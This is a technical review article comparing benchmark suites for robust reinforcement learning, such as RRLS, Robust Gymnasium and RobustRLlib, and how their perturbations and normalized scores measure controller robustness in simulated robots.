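TD3 thus scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3. On Walker, for example, the worst-case returns across the mesh were 114.41 for TD3, 2,214.16 for M2TD3 and 1,318.36 for domain randomization. Domain randomization therefore scores (1,318.36 − 114.41) / (2,214.16 − 114.41) ≈ 0.57, which means it achieved 57% of M2TD3's improvement over TD3 in worst-case return.

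| Worst case | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

M2TD3 scored highest on every task except HalfCheetah, where domain randomization scored higher by an insignificant margin. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced that it gains little from training for the worst case. RARL beat domain randomization on Ant and HumanoidStandup but lost to it on the other three tasks. The paper's text reverses these two results, but its raw returns agree with the table.

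NR-MDP did worse than plain TD3 on all five tasks, though its mean score of −0.58 exaggerates the deficit. Most of the deficit comes from HumanoidStandup, where TD3 and M2TD3 were only 7,324 points apart. That gap is less than half the standard deviation of either method across seeds, so dividing by it turns random variation between seeds into large scores. Over the other four tasks, NR-MDP averaged about −0.18.

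NR-MDP was also at a disadvantage because it trained around the nominal physics, whereas domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on the same ranges of mass and friction as in the test. Zouitine and colleagues separately ran NR-MDP's policies against the adversary used in training. On Walker, the mean return against this adversary was 5,170, compared with an average of 1,501 over the mesh and a worst case of 16. The policy had learned to cope with interference in its motor commands, but this did not carry over to changes in mass and friction, although the method's rationale suggests it should.

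### Scores on average

The same runs produced the average-case scores.

| Average case | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 | −0.58 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −1.08 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

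Domain randomization, which optimizes this average directly, had the highest average on every task. On Ant, its average return was 7,501, against 5,577 for M2TD3, but its return in the worst physics was only 20, against 2,323. On HalfCheetah, RARL raised the worst-case return from −546 to −212 but lowered the average from 2,351 to 207. A controller with returns this low is hardly usable, and Zouitine and colleagues cite RARL as a robust method whose policies may lack practical value.

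Both reference points are trained controllers with weaknesses, so a normalized score of 1 doesn't mean that a controller works well. M2TD3's worst-case return was about half its average on Walker and HalfCheetah, and less than a quarter of it on Hopper. The scale therefore has no fixed maximum, and it also depends on M2TD3 beating TD3. If M2TD3 did worse, the denominator would be negative, and methods worse than TD3 would appear better. The absolute value in the formula prevents this, but M2TD3 then scores −1, as it did on three of the 11 tasks for which Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson published average-case scores.

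### Other scores on the same ranges

Separate training runs can produce different worst-case scores on the same mesh. The IWOCS paper applies the same normalization to the returns that Tanabe and colleagues published for the same ranges in 2022. On the five three-parameter tasks, those returns give a worst-case mean of 0.79 for domain randomization and −0.01 for RARL, compared with 0.52 and 0.33 in the RRLS experiments. Part of RARL's gain probably comes from its base algorithm, since Tanabe and colleagues built it on DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. That can't explain the change for domain randomization, which used TD3 both times. Researchers comparing a new method with these should therefore retrain them instead of copying published scores.

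IWOCS outperformed M2TD3 on average over 11 tasks with two or three parameters, with a mean worst-case score of 2.04 for its mesh version and 1.88 for its CMA-ES version. Two Hopper tasks, on which the mesh version scored 6.52 and 4.94, account for much of the lead. Without them, its mean is 1.22, and on both Ant tasks it did much worse than M2TD3. IWOCS also trains a series of policies and switches between them, which makes its controller more complicated.

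### ODRL: some practice in the new physics

In the RRLS test, the controller has to cope with many versions of the physics and can't learn from any of them. But an engineer with a new robot often has a good simulator and a little data from the real machine. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this case, which it calls off-dynamics reinforcement learning. It pairs a source environment, where data are plentiful, with a target environment, where data are scarce. The two have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in their dynamics. The aim is a high return in the target, regardless of the return in the source.

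Chen and colleagues therefore list ODRL under related settings and RRLS among the benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning. ODRL measures adaptation to one known change, so it has no uncertainty set to search and no worst-case score. In its main experiments, each algorithm gets a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target environment. Either environment can also be offline, so that the algorithm receives only recorded data from it. For most tasks, the target recordings contain only 5,000 steps, because with more data an algorithm could learn the task without the source.

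The changes in ODRL are more varied than those in RRLS. For Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, Lyu and colleagues multiply friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restrict the rotation of joints as if they were broken, or change the size of limbs. This yields 80 tasks. Another 18 change the layout of a maze that Ant has to cross, and 24 impair the fingers of a robotic hand. The score for a policy with return $J$ is

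$$100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where both reference returns come from the target environment. A score of 100 therefore means that the policy matches an expert, which is easier to interpret than a 1 in RRLS.

No algorithm did best on every task. PAR led on the walking and running tasks but failed on the hand tasks, and no algorithm achieved a meaningful return in the mazes. Training SAC, a standard algorithm, on pooled data from the source and target environments worked surprisingly well on many tasks. The size of the change was a poor predictor of difficulty, as nearly all methods coped with the most severe restriction on the Ant's ankles. Performance in the source was also a poor predictor of performance in the target. On Ant with half the usual friction, VGDF did well in the target but poorly in the source, while DARC learned a fairly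 good policy for the source but struggled in the target.

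## What did the broader suites add?

RRLS varies masses, friction and outside forces on six tasks. It doesn't test noisy sensors, robot hands or controllers that work from camera images, but other suites do. Robust Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, is especially broad, with several kinds of disturbance and more than sixty tasks.

### A decision process with disruptors

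Gu and colleagues add functions called disruptors to the usual Markov decision process. At each step, the environment produces a state $s_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The observation disruptor alters both before they reach the controller:

$$\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t), \qquad \tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t).$$

The policy chooses an action $a_t$ in response to $\tilde{s}_t$, and the action disruptor turns it into the action the robot carries out, $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$. The next state is drawn from $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$. The environment disruptor determines $p$, which may differ from the nominal physics $p^0$, and can also change the reward function. If every disruptor leaves its input unchanged, the result is the ordinary task.

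The controller's goal is to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t r(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$. This sum uses the environment's rewards, so noise in the observed reward can disrupt learning but isn't included in the score. The formula contains no minimum or average over an uncertainty set, so to get a worst-case score, a researcher has to test many disruptor settings and take the lowest return. The RRLS mesh automates this process.

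Delays fit this scheme poorly. Gu and colleagues list them among the causes of faulty observations, but $D_s$ receives only the current state, and a delayed reading comes from an earlier state. The suite's four standard modes also omit delays, although delays alone steadily lowered returns in the Real-World RL suite.

### Four modes

In the random mode, a disruptor adds noise from a normal or uniform distribution. In the adversarial mode, another algorithm chooses disturbances, within set limits, to worsen the controller's performance. Both modes work with every disruptor, while the other two modes apply only to the environment. An internal dynamic shift changes the robot, such as by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An external disturbance changes the robot's surroundings, such as the wind, the friction or the distance between a robot arm and its table.

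The user also chooses when a disruptor acts. It can act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments, either throughout training or only in the final test.

The modes overlap in practice. Gu and colleagues give wind as an example of an external disturbance, but in their experiments they count changes in gravity and wind as an internal shift.

### Building a test

A user first picks a task from one of eleven families. Three families use robots from MuJoCo: the standard walkers and runners, versions with safety limits, and versions in which several agents share one body. Four families use robot arms or arms with hands, which push objects, open doors or work in a simulated kitchen. The others are a robot hand that turns small objects, a humanoid with two such hands, mazes, and simple games such as car racing. The user then chooses a disruptor, its mode and its timing.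 Not every combination exists, and changes to the environment itself are available mainly for the MuJoCo tasks and for robosuite, a family of robot-arm tasks.

To add Gaussian noise to the observations of HalfCheetah, for example, the user selects that task, the observation disruptor and the random mode, then sets a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. For a post-training test, the user trains a controller on the nominal task and switches the noise on afterward. The user puts these settings in a configuration object and passes it to the environment with each action. The environment moves the runner and returns the 17 readings with noise added, and the controller uses them to choose its next action.

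Even this simple test can be misunderstood. Gu and colleagues call the number a standard deviation in their experiments but a variance when they define the noise, and a variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.32. The readings also have different units. An error of 0.1 is about 6 degrees on a joint angle, which is a lot for a running robot, but it hardly matters in the speed reading of a joint that turns at several radians per second. The same setting can therefore disrupt one robot much more than another.

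### What Gu and colleagues ran

The noise experiments on HalfCheetah used PPO and SAC, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 on the observations or the actions. For PPO, Gu and colleagues ran both in-training and post-training tests. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reanalyzes the post-training PPO results. Observation noise caused large losses at both strengths. Action noise caused smaller losses that grew more between 0.1 and 0.15.

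The suite's test of reward noise is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues trained PPO policies with noisy rewards, tested them without noise, and found that they did better than one trained normally. They suggest that disturbances in training may improve performance under ideal conditions. They may be right, but as the taxonomy paper points out, this test compares differently trained policies and doesn't measure how much a fixed policy loses under noise.

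OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, trained on the Ant task while gravity rose and fell between one and two times its normal strength and wind varied by 20% in each direction. In a second test, the Hopper's torso and foot changed length during training. OMPO did much worse in both tests than in an unchanging environment. For the Ant, some of the drop in performance may come from stronger gravity, which averaged one and a half times normal, rather than from the changes in gravity. Training under constant gravity at that average would separate the two effects.

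On robosuite, the team compared three robust algorithms, RSC, ATLA and DBC, in two tasks. One task changed the distance to a door and the height of its handle together, and the other changed the position and color of an object together. RSC's returns were steadier than those of the other two. The team also compared PCRPO with CRPO, an older algorithm, on a walking robot with safety limits, adding noise to the robot's actions or to its observed safety costs. PCRPO was more robust to this noise.

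These two results aren't necessarily wrong, but they need some caution. RSC's inventors designed it to resist misleading correlations, and both robosuite tasks contain correlated changes. Some of the people who built Robust Gymnasium and chose its tests also had a stake in the winners. Shi and Chi are among RSC's inventors, and Gu and Jin helped invent PCRPO.

The most unusual experiment used a language model as the adversary. It received the Ant's current readings and the current and previous rewards, and returned altered readings. These hurt PPO's performance more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. The comparison is fair only if the language model stayed within the same limits as the noise. In the published example code, those limits appear only in the instructions to the model, and the code uses its answer as the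 observation without checking it. The stronger effect could therefore come from larger changes as well as better-chosen ones. Repeating the test would also require the same version of the language model.

The OMPO, robosuite and safety tests were all in-training, as was one in which two agents shared the HalfCheetah's body. Gu and colleagues don't specify which kind the language-model test was.

The experiments cover seven tasks from four of the eleven families, with no results for the mazes, the kitchen, the hands, the humanoid or the games. The software can combine disruptors at different points of the loop, such as a noisy sensor with a heavier robot, but no experiment tested this. Complete coverage would be unreasonable to expect, because sixty tasks with noise on the observations, actions or rewards at just two strengths would already make 360 tests. But the results appear only as learning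 curves from three to five random seeds, without tables of scores, so later researchers have few numbers to compare against.

### Disturbed images

A controller that works from camera images can fail even when the physics, sensors and motors are unchanged from training. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes only the images in six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. It moves the camera, changes the colors of objects and plays videos in the background. The strength of the camera and color changes ranges from 0 to 1. The Easy level sets both to 0.1 and uses four background videos, while Medium sets both to 0.2 and uses eight. A camera setting of 0.1 allows each viewing angle to shift by up to 9 degrees, which a person would barely notice.

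These mild changes greatly reduced returns, even though the controllers trained with them. Stone and colleagues combined the QT-Opt algorithm with random cropping of the images, and it had a mean return of 820 on the undisturbed tasks. This fell to 343 at Easy and 103 at Medium when the distractions moved during the episode. At Medium, the algorithms barely did better than a controller whose camera faced backward.

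Stone and colleagues also tested each distraction alone, at the same strength as in the combined test. For QT-Opt at the Easy level, the camera changes left 80% of the return, the colors 97% and the backgrounds 87%. If these effects multiplied, the three together would leave 68%, but they left 42%. In all 16 such comparisons, the combined loss was larger than multiplication would give. Visual distractions, at least, do make one another worse. The Real-World RL suite's scores could not show whether the same was true of its perturbations.

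### Classical controllers under the same disturbances

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to test learned controllers and traditional ones, which engineers calculate from the equations of motion, under the same disturbances. Its tasks use a pole on a cart and two simplified quadrotor drones. A user can vary masses and lengths, apply outside forces to the robot, or disturb commands and readings with noise, a sudden step or a short impulse. The suite has no named severity levels, and the published tests increase each disturbance gradually.

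In their main robustness test, Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole. This harmed PPO more than it harmed LQR, a classical controller, or GP-MPC, which plans ahead with equations of motion and learns to correct their errors. They suggest that even an inexact model of the physics helps a controller cope with similar systems. PPO became more robust when it trained on random pole lengths. RAP, which trains against adversaries that disturb its commands, tolerated noisy commands well but coped less well with a changed pole. NR-MDP had the same weakness in the RRLS experiments, so training against disturbed commands has failed to prepare controllers for changed physics in two separate suites. The comparison with classical control is less firm because it depends on how carefully each controller was tuned and covers one simple task for which good equations exist.

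### Attacks on observations

Random noise rarely hits a controller's weakest point. An attacker who can inspect the policy's neural network can calculate which small change to the observation will do the most harm. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, standardized tests of this kind for a simulated moon lander and a highway driving task. The simplest attack, FGSM, changes an observation $o$ to

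$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}(\pi, o)\right),$$

where the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which each reading should move and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. A second attack, PGD, takes ten smaller steps, and a third changes only the most influential readings. There are five strengths, with $\varepsilon$ at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The score is the area under the curve of return against $\varepsilon$, divided by the area for the same controller without an attack, so 1 means no loss.

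Mohan and colleagues attacked trained controllers, with and without defenses that clean up the observations. On the lander, PGD cut SAC's score to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. Other defenses did more harm than the attacks. On the highway, no attack lowered SAC's score, but a detector meant to replace suspicious readings reduced it to between 0.15 and 0.17. The score can also be misleading when a controller performs poorly even without attacks. PPO scored 1.28 to 1.47 on the lander under attack. Mohan and colleagues attributed this to its poor normal performance, which small disturbances sometimes improved by accident.

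### Muscles

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated human body with 416 muscles, whereas most simulated robots have a motor at each joint. The muscles respond with a lag and often overlap in function. The 22 tasks range from standing to climbing stairs and opening a door. One robustness test adds noise to the muscle commands, another adds noise to the observations, and a third multiplies muscle force by random factors. Each test uses five perturbation strengths, from 0 to 0.20 for commands and muscle force and from 0 to 0.10 for observations. The robustness score is the area under the curve of success rate against perturbation strength, on a scale from 0 to 100.

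| Method | Mean success (%) | Commands | Observations | Muscle force | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynSyn-SAC | 52.0 | 46.7 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
| DepRL | 48.4 | 53.1 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 43.7 |
| SAC | 12.8 | 15.4 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| PPO | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

DynSyn-SAC, which exploits the way muscles work in groups, succeeded most often, while DepRL, which explores movements more effectively, had the higher mean robustness. The two-point difference is small, and Ou and colleagues report no measure of spread for it, so it doesn't establish a clear winner. The two controllers differ more on individual tests. DepRL did better with disturbed commands and muscle force but worse with noisy observations, so the ranking depends on which faults an engineer expects. PPO's low scores show that the measure also reflects how well a controller does the task without disturbances.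 The curve includes undisturbed episodes, so a controller that can't do the task gets a low robustness score even if disturbances make it no worse.

### Piano playing

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the disruptors of Robust Gymnasium but fixes the strength of each at Low, Medium and High levels. In its tasks, one to five robot hands play a piano from a digital score. The perturbations affect the actions, observations, rewards, gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, or the starting position of the hands. The three levels are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for actions and observations, and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 meters per second squared for gravity. Users can also choose normal noise, uniform noise or a constant shift.

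Disturbing PPO's actions and starting positions lowered its reward most, while changing friction and gravity generally had less effect. PPO also did worse as Xu and colleagues combined more perturbations, from noisy observations alone to five kinds at once.

Their most useful finding for other suites is that reward alone can make agents look more robust than they are. In one test, two agents controlled four hands with observation noise of 0.05. The agents' reward stayed close to that of agents without noise, but their F1 score, which falls when they press wrong keys or miss right ones, dropped from about 0.29 to 0.15. The reward may have stayed high because it includes credit for moving fingers near the correct keys.

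### A toolkit or a fixed test

Robust Gymnasium lets researchers build many different tests. Gu and colleagues suggest an order of difficulty, from random to adversarial disturbances and from small robots to large ones, and they list disturbance strengths that they found informative. But they don't define a standard set of tasks and disturbances for testing every new algorithm. Two papers can therefore both use the suite to report results for HalfCheetah with observation noise, yet differ in the noise, its timing and whether the controller trained with it.

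*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a study of planning controllers, defines its own five disturbances but sorts them by Gu and colleagues' categories. It applies them only in tests after training. They include a change in gravity, a steady force and one or two sudden kicks per episode. Even within one category, different papers use very different disturbance strengths.

| Test | Noise on observations |
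|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0 |
| Gu and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 0.1 or 0.15 |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 |
| *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* | Scaled to the variation in the readings |

Using the same noise value in these tests wouldn't make them comparable, since 0.1 means different things for a joint angle, a speed and a piano key. Scaling the noise to each reading's normal variation, as in the last row, largely solves the units problem and would be a sensible default for a toolkit.

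The online documentation of Robust Gymnasium now lists at least 170 tasks and describes the code as under active development, so a paper needs to report the version it used along with every setting.

Fixed tests also have drawbacks. The RRLS mesh produces comparable scores for changes in mass and friction but none for a faulty sensor. If many researchers use the same few tests, they may also develop algorithms that suit those tests and little else. An engineer who expects a particular fault, such as a slipping gripper, can use a toolkit to build a test for it. In that case, matching the test to the machine matters more than comparing results with other papers.

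One suite can serve both purposes if its designers publish a default test and leave the other settings open. The Real-World RL suite did this in 2020 by letting users either load a complete severity level with one word or set every perturbation themselves. Robust Gymnasium's design would allow the same arrangement. The published comparison in RobustRLlib, which spans 273 perturbation configurations, is a step toward it.

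## How do current robust algorithms fare when all are tested on one grid?

Earlier suites supplied perturbations, which their designers tried on a handful of algorithms. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues published on October 26, 2026, also supplies 17 algorithms designed for robustness and six standard ones, all with the same interface. Its experiments are the broadest comparison of robust algorithms so far. Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi worked on both RobustRLlib and the earlier Robust Gymnasium, and the new library keeps that suite's method of adding random noise.

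### Seven fields for each perturbation

RobustRLlib describes every perturbation with the same seven fields, and only the schedule is optional. One test pushes the torso of Hopper, the one-legged robot, while it hops. That test has the following fields.

| Field | What it sets | Value for the shove |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the perturbation enters the control loop | Dynamics |
| Factor | The quantity that changes | Outside force on the torso |
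| Mode | How the software constructs the change | Non-stationary |
| Magnitude | The distance from nominal conditions | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | When the software draws new random values | A new direction for every shove |
| Schedule | When the perturbation is active | 12 control steps in every 250 |
| Seed | The starting point for the random draws | Any whole number, such as 7 |

One control step in Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, so each shove lasts about a tenth of a second and a new one comes every two seconds. The seed lets another laboratory repeat the shoves in the same directions.

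The source of a perturbation can be the dynamics, the observations, the actions, the rewards or safety costs, the timing, or the semantics of the task. Its mode can be random, adversarial, fixed or varying over the episode, and users can combine several perturbations in a stated order. One kind of observation noise scales with each reading's normal variation, which avoids the problem of readings having different units. Observation delays can last a fraction of a control step, because the software stores past readings with their times and interpolates between them. The Real-World RL suite counts delays in whole steps.

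### Where the 273 configurations come from

Each complete set of fields is one perturbation configuration. The headline total of 273 combines three separate experiments.

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms (14 robust and six standard) and 220 configurations. Eight of the algorithms learn online, by interacting with the task, and the other 12 learn offline, from about a million recorded steps per task. Each group is tested on 110 configurations, so no algorithm is tested on all 220. Both sets of configurations include the same 72 changes to gravity, body and motor strength on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, which leaves 148 different tests. The online set also includes a reaching robot arm, a maze and a car-racing game that the controller plays from images. The offline set also includes a robot hand that opens a door, another maze and a lunar lander.

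The second experiment has 22 perturbations of Hopper, covering observations, actions, dynamics, timing and rewards. Chen and colleagues count each one twice, once for online and once for offline algorithms, which gives 44 configurations. The remaining nine come from tests of compound perturbations. They test Hopper with three sources of perturbation, first separately and then all at once (four configurations). They do the same with four sources for Pusher, a robot arm that pushes an object (five configurations). The total excludes the experiments on more advanced robots.

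In the main comparison, every algorithm starts from the nominal task and trains by its own method, which in some cases includes changing the physics. Chen and colleagues then freeze the policy and run it on the grid. With five training seeds and 20 episodes per configuration, each algorithm is scored on 11,000 perturbed episodes. For rewards, the team instead applies the perturbations during training and tests the resulting policies under nominal conditions.

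The main grid consists almost entirely of changes to the physics, counting motor strength as physics, as the library does. The only exceptions among its 220 configurations are eight mazes in which an adversary interferes with the controller's actions. Noise and delays appear only in the smaller experiments on Hopper and Pusher and in the tests of more advanced robots.

### The score

Chen and colleagues convert the mean return $\bar{R}$ on each task to a normalized score:

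$$S(\bar{R}) = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Each task uses the same two reference returns for every algorithm and perturbation. On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20.27, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234.3, the return of an expert. A mean return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100.

RobustRLlib's scoring formula has the same form as ODRL's, but its references stay fixed when the physics change, while ODRL's expert comes from the perturbed environment. So if a robot with weak motors can't run as fast as a normal one, even the best possible controller loses points in RobustRLlib. A score of 100 also means different things on different tasks. On Hopper it matches an expert, in the car-racing game it matches the official threshold for solving the task, and on the lander it matches IQL, a standard offline algorithm, under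 nominal conditions.

The team averages the results over the configurations of each factor, then over the factors of each task, then over tasks. The final scores measure average-case performance, so they can hide failures like that of domain randomization on Ant in RRLS, even though the paper introduces robust reinforcement learning with the worst-case formula.

### A lead that halves

The grid has four severity levels, Q1 to Q4. On the three running and hopping tasks, these levels change one quantity by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every level, but their lead fell from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4. On Hopper, 10.3 points is a difference in return of about 335.

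Both groups did worse as the perturbations grew, but the robust group lost 5.2 points more than the standard group between Q1 and Q4, so its lead was largest where conditions were closest to nominal. This may be partly because a higher score has further to fall. Still, a method that protected a controller against strong perturbations should show a growing lead as the perturbations increased, at least until the task became impossible.

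Some of that advantage also comes from the algorithms the robust methods build on. Chen and colleagues chart the scores of individual methods and tabulate the gains by family. The table below compares each family first with its own base algorithms and then with the mean of all six standard algorithms.

| Family | Methods | Gain over own base (95% interval) | Gain over all standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
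| Online, changed learning rule | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, perturbed training environment | RARL, domain randomization | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | RFQI, RORL, ATLA | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | RSC, RAMBO | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

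The three methods in the last row learn a model of the physics from recorded data and train on the futures that the model generates. They have the largest lead over the standard algorithms, at 9.8 points, but all three build on IQL, and they lead IQL itself by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Most of their advantage therefore comes from IQL. The comparison with all six standard algorithms also mixes tasks, because only four of the six are offline algorithms, which were tested on the offline half of the grid.

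The gains over base algorithms are a better measure of what robust training adds, but some of them come from a single method. RFQI, RAMBO and RORL (which the team treats as its strongest offline method) have no matching base algorithm in the experiment, so the figure of 3.8 comes from ATLA alone and the figure of −0.1 from RSC alone.

Online methods show clearer gains than offline methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because their fixed recordings may contain little that resembles the perturbed conditions. Offline algorithms also tend to be cautious about actions that the recordings don't cover, which limits how far they can adapt.

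Among the base algorithms, those that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally scored higher on running and hopping, while those that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in the online maze and the car-racing game. A robust method built on PPO may therefore score lower than one built on SAC for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Methods that do well outside their specialty

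The experiments that perturbed one source at a time tested 14 robust methods and two standard ones. They ran on Hopper, except for a test of semantic changes, which used a door-manipulation task and included only the online methods. Among the online methods, domain randomization with SAC (DR-SAC) did best when the dynamics changed and when actions arrived late, while ATLA-SA did best with perturbed observations and perturbed actions. The best offline method varied by source.

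*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced ATLA, which trains a second neural network, the adversary, to alter the controller's observations so that the controller earns as little reward as possible. The adversary and controller learn in turns, as in RARL. The adversary does not change the robot's true state. ATLA-SA adds a penalty for policies whose actions change sharply when an observation changes slightly. It also gives the controller a memory of the last 100 steps so that it can detect a lasting fault.

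The online results show that training for one kind of perturbation can help with another, but they don't fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict where it does best. Domain randomization, which targets changed dynamics, and ATLA-SA, which targets perturbed observations, each beat the other methods in its own area. Their other wins came when actions were delayed or perturbed. None of the library's methods target those perturbations, so the winner had to be a method designed for something else.

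ATLA-SA did well with perturbed actions, perhaps because it trains with false readings. Those readings make it choose wrong actions, so it gets plenty of practice at recovering from them. Judging by NR-MDP's results in RRLS, such practice may not help with changed physics. DR-SAC's lead with late actions is more surprising, because DR-SAC has no memory, which would help a controller allow for a delay. But the longest action delay in this experiment was one step, whereas the Easy level of the Real-World RL suite delays actions by three.

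ATLA-SA's lead with perturbed observations is open to doubt on technical grounds. Two of the five observation tests are attacks that calculate the most harmful change to a reading, and according to the library's description, they need a policy without memory. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they ran these attacks on ATLA-SA, which has memory.

DR-SAC trained on changes of up to 10% for the running and hopping tasks, the same range as Q1. Training on a wider range may not reduce its losses at higher levels. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained algorithms with several widths of domain randomization and tested them in 15 altered environments per task. Wide ranges didn't consistently beat narrow ones, even though the wide ranges overlapped with the test conditions. On a task where a robotic finger spins an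 object, a narrow range worked well although every altered test lay outside it. No type of algorithm benefited more than the others from domain randomization.

### Compound perturbations

For the compound tests, Chen and colleagues used their strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and their strongest offline method, RORL. RORL trains its policy to act almost the same when an observation changes slightly, and lowers its estimate of the return wherever its ten critics disagree. The perturbation ranges for the two tasks came from earlier work on real robots.

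Hopper had altered masses, friction and motor strength, occasional shoves, noise on its motor commands, and actions that arrived one or two steps late. The delay alone lowered the score by about two thirds, though it was only 8 to 16 milliseconds. A late correction can make Hopper fall, as with the unstable robots in the Real-World RL suite. Changing the dynamics lowered the score even more.

Changed dynamics also lowered the score most on Pusher. The next most harmful perturbation was a semantic one, moving the goal by 25 centimeters, which lowered the score by about a quarter. The ranking of perturbations after the first therefore depends on the task, so an engineer can't apply the ranking from a hopping robot to a robot arm.

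When all the perturbations acted at once, both methods fell below half their nominal score and did worse than under any one perturbation alone. For Hopper, if delay alone removes two thirds of the score, at most about a third can remain under the combination.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for large models that control robots, the models succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts under single perturbations, but in only 9.2% to 12.9% under three combinations of perturbations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that a combination can do more harm than each of its parts without the parts making one another worse, since independent losses also add up. But these losses seem too large to be independent. Even if every single perturbation had cut success to 69.6%, independent failures would have left about 48% with two perturbations and 34% with three. Good results on separate tests are therefore a poor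 basis for predicting what happens when perturbations coincide.

### A humanoid, a drawer and a joint limit

Chen and colleagues also tested five controllers on two simulated robots in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel. The Unitree G1, a humanoid, has to walk, and a Franka arm has to open a drawer. The controllers are PPO and four methods that build on it: PPO with domain randomization (DR-PPO), ATLA, and two robust methods with safety limits, RAMU and SPiDR. These tests have their own protocol, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

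The team scored performance and safety separately. For the humanoid, the performance score was its return in five conditions beyond the training ranges, such as very slippery ground or 50% more mass. Safety was the share of episodes in which it stayed up for 20 seconds with its actions delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest performance scores stayed up in only about a quarter of the episodes with delays. SPiDR had the highest return and stayed up most often when tested with delays alone.

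The contrast was sharper with the drawer, where an attempt succeeded if the arm pulled the drawer out more than 30 centimeters. DR-PPO and SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under changed conditions. The team also recorded a penalty whenever the arm's joints came too close to their limits and allowed a total penalty of 20 per episode. SPiDR stayed within that total in 84% of episodes, and DR-PPO never did.

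DR-PPO's 0% looks worse than it is, because nothing in its training discouraged it from straining the joints. The result shows that a controller's return can fail to reflect damage to the machine, but it doesn't show that domain randomization is useless for safety. A fairer comparison would use domain randomization with the same cost budget in its training objective. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, provides that comparison.

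SPiDR uses domain randomization but adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulator is unreliable. At each step, it asks $n$ simulated copies of the robot, each with different physics, to predict the next state. If $c(s,a)$ is the ordinary safety cost, SPiDR trains with

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\left(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\right),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the state that copy $i$ predicts and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the copies agree about where a foot will land, the penalty is close to zero. If some predict a stumble and others don't, the action counts as costly even when it turns out well in simulation. The policy has to keep the expected total of $\tilde{c}$ within the budget, so it learns to avoid situations in which small differences in the physics have large effects. Chen and colleagues used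 eight copies.

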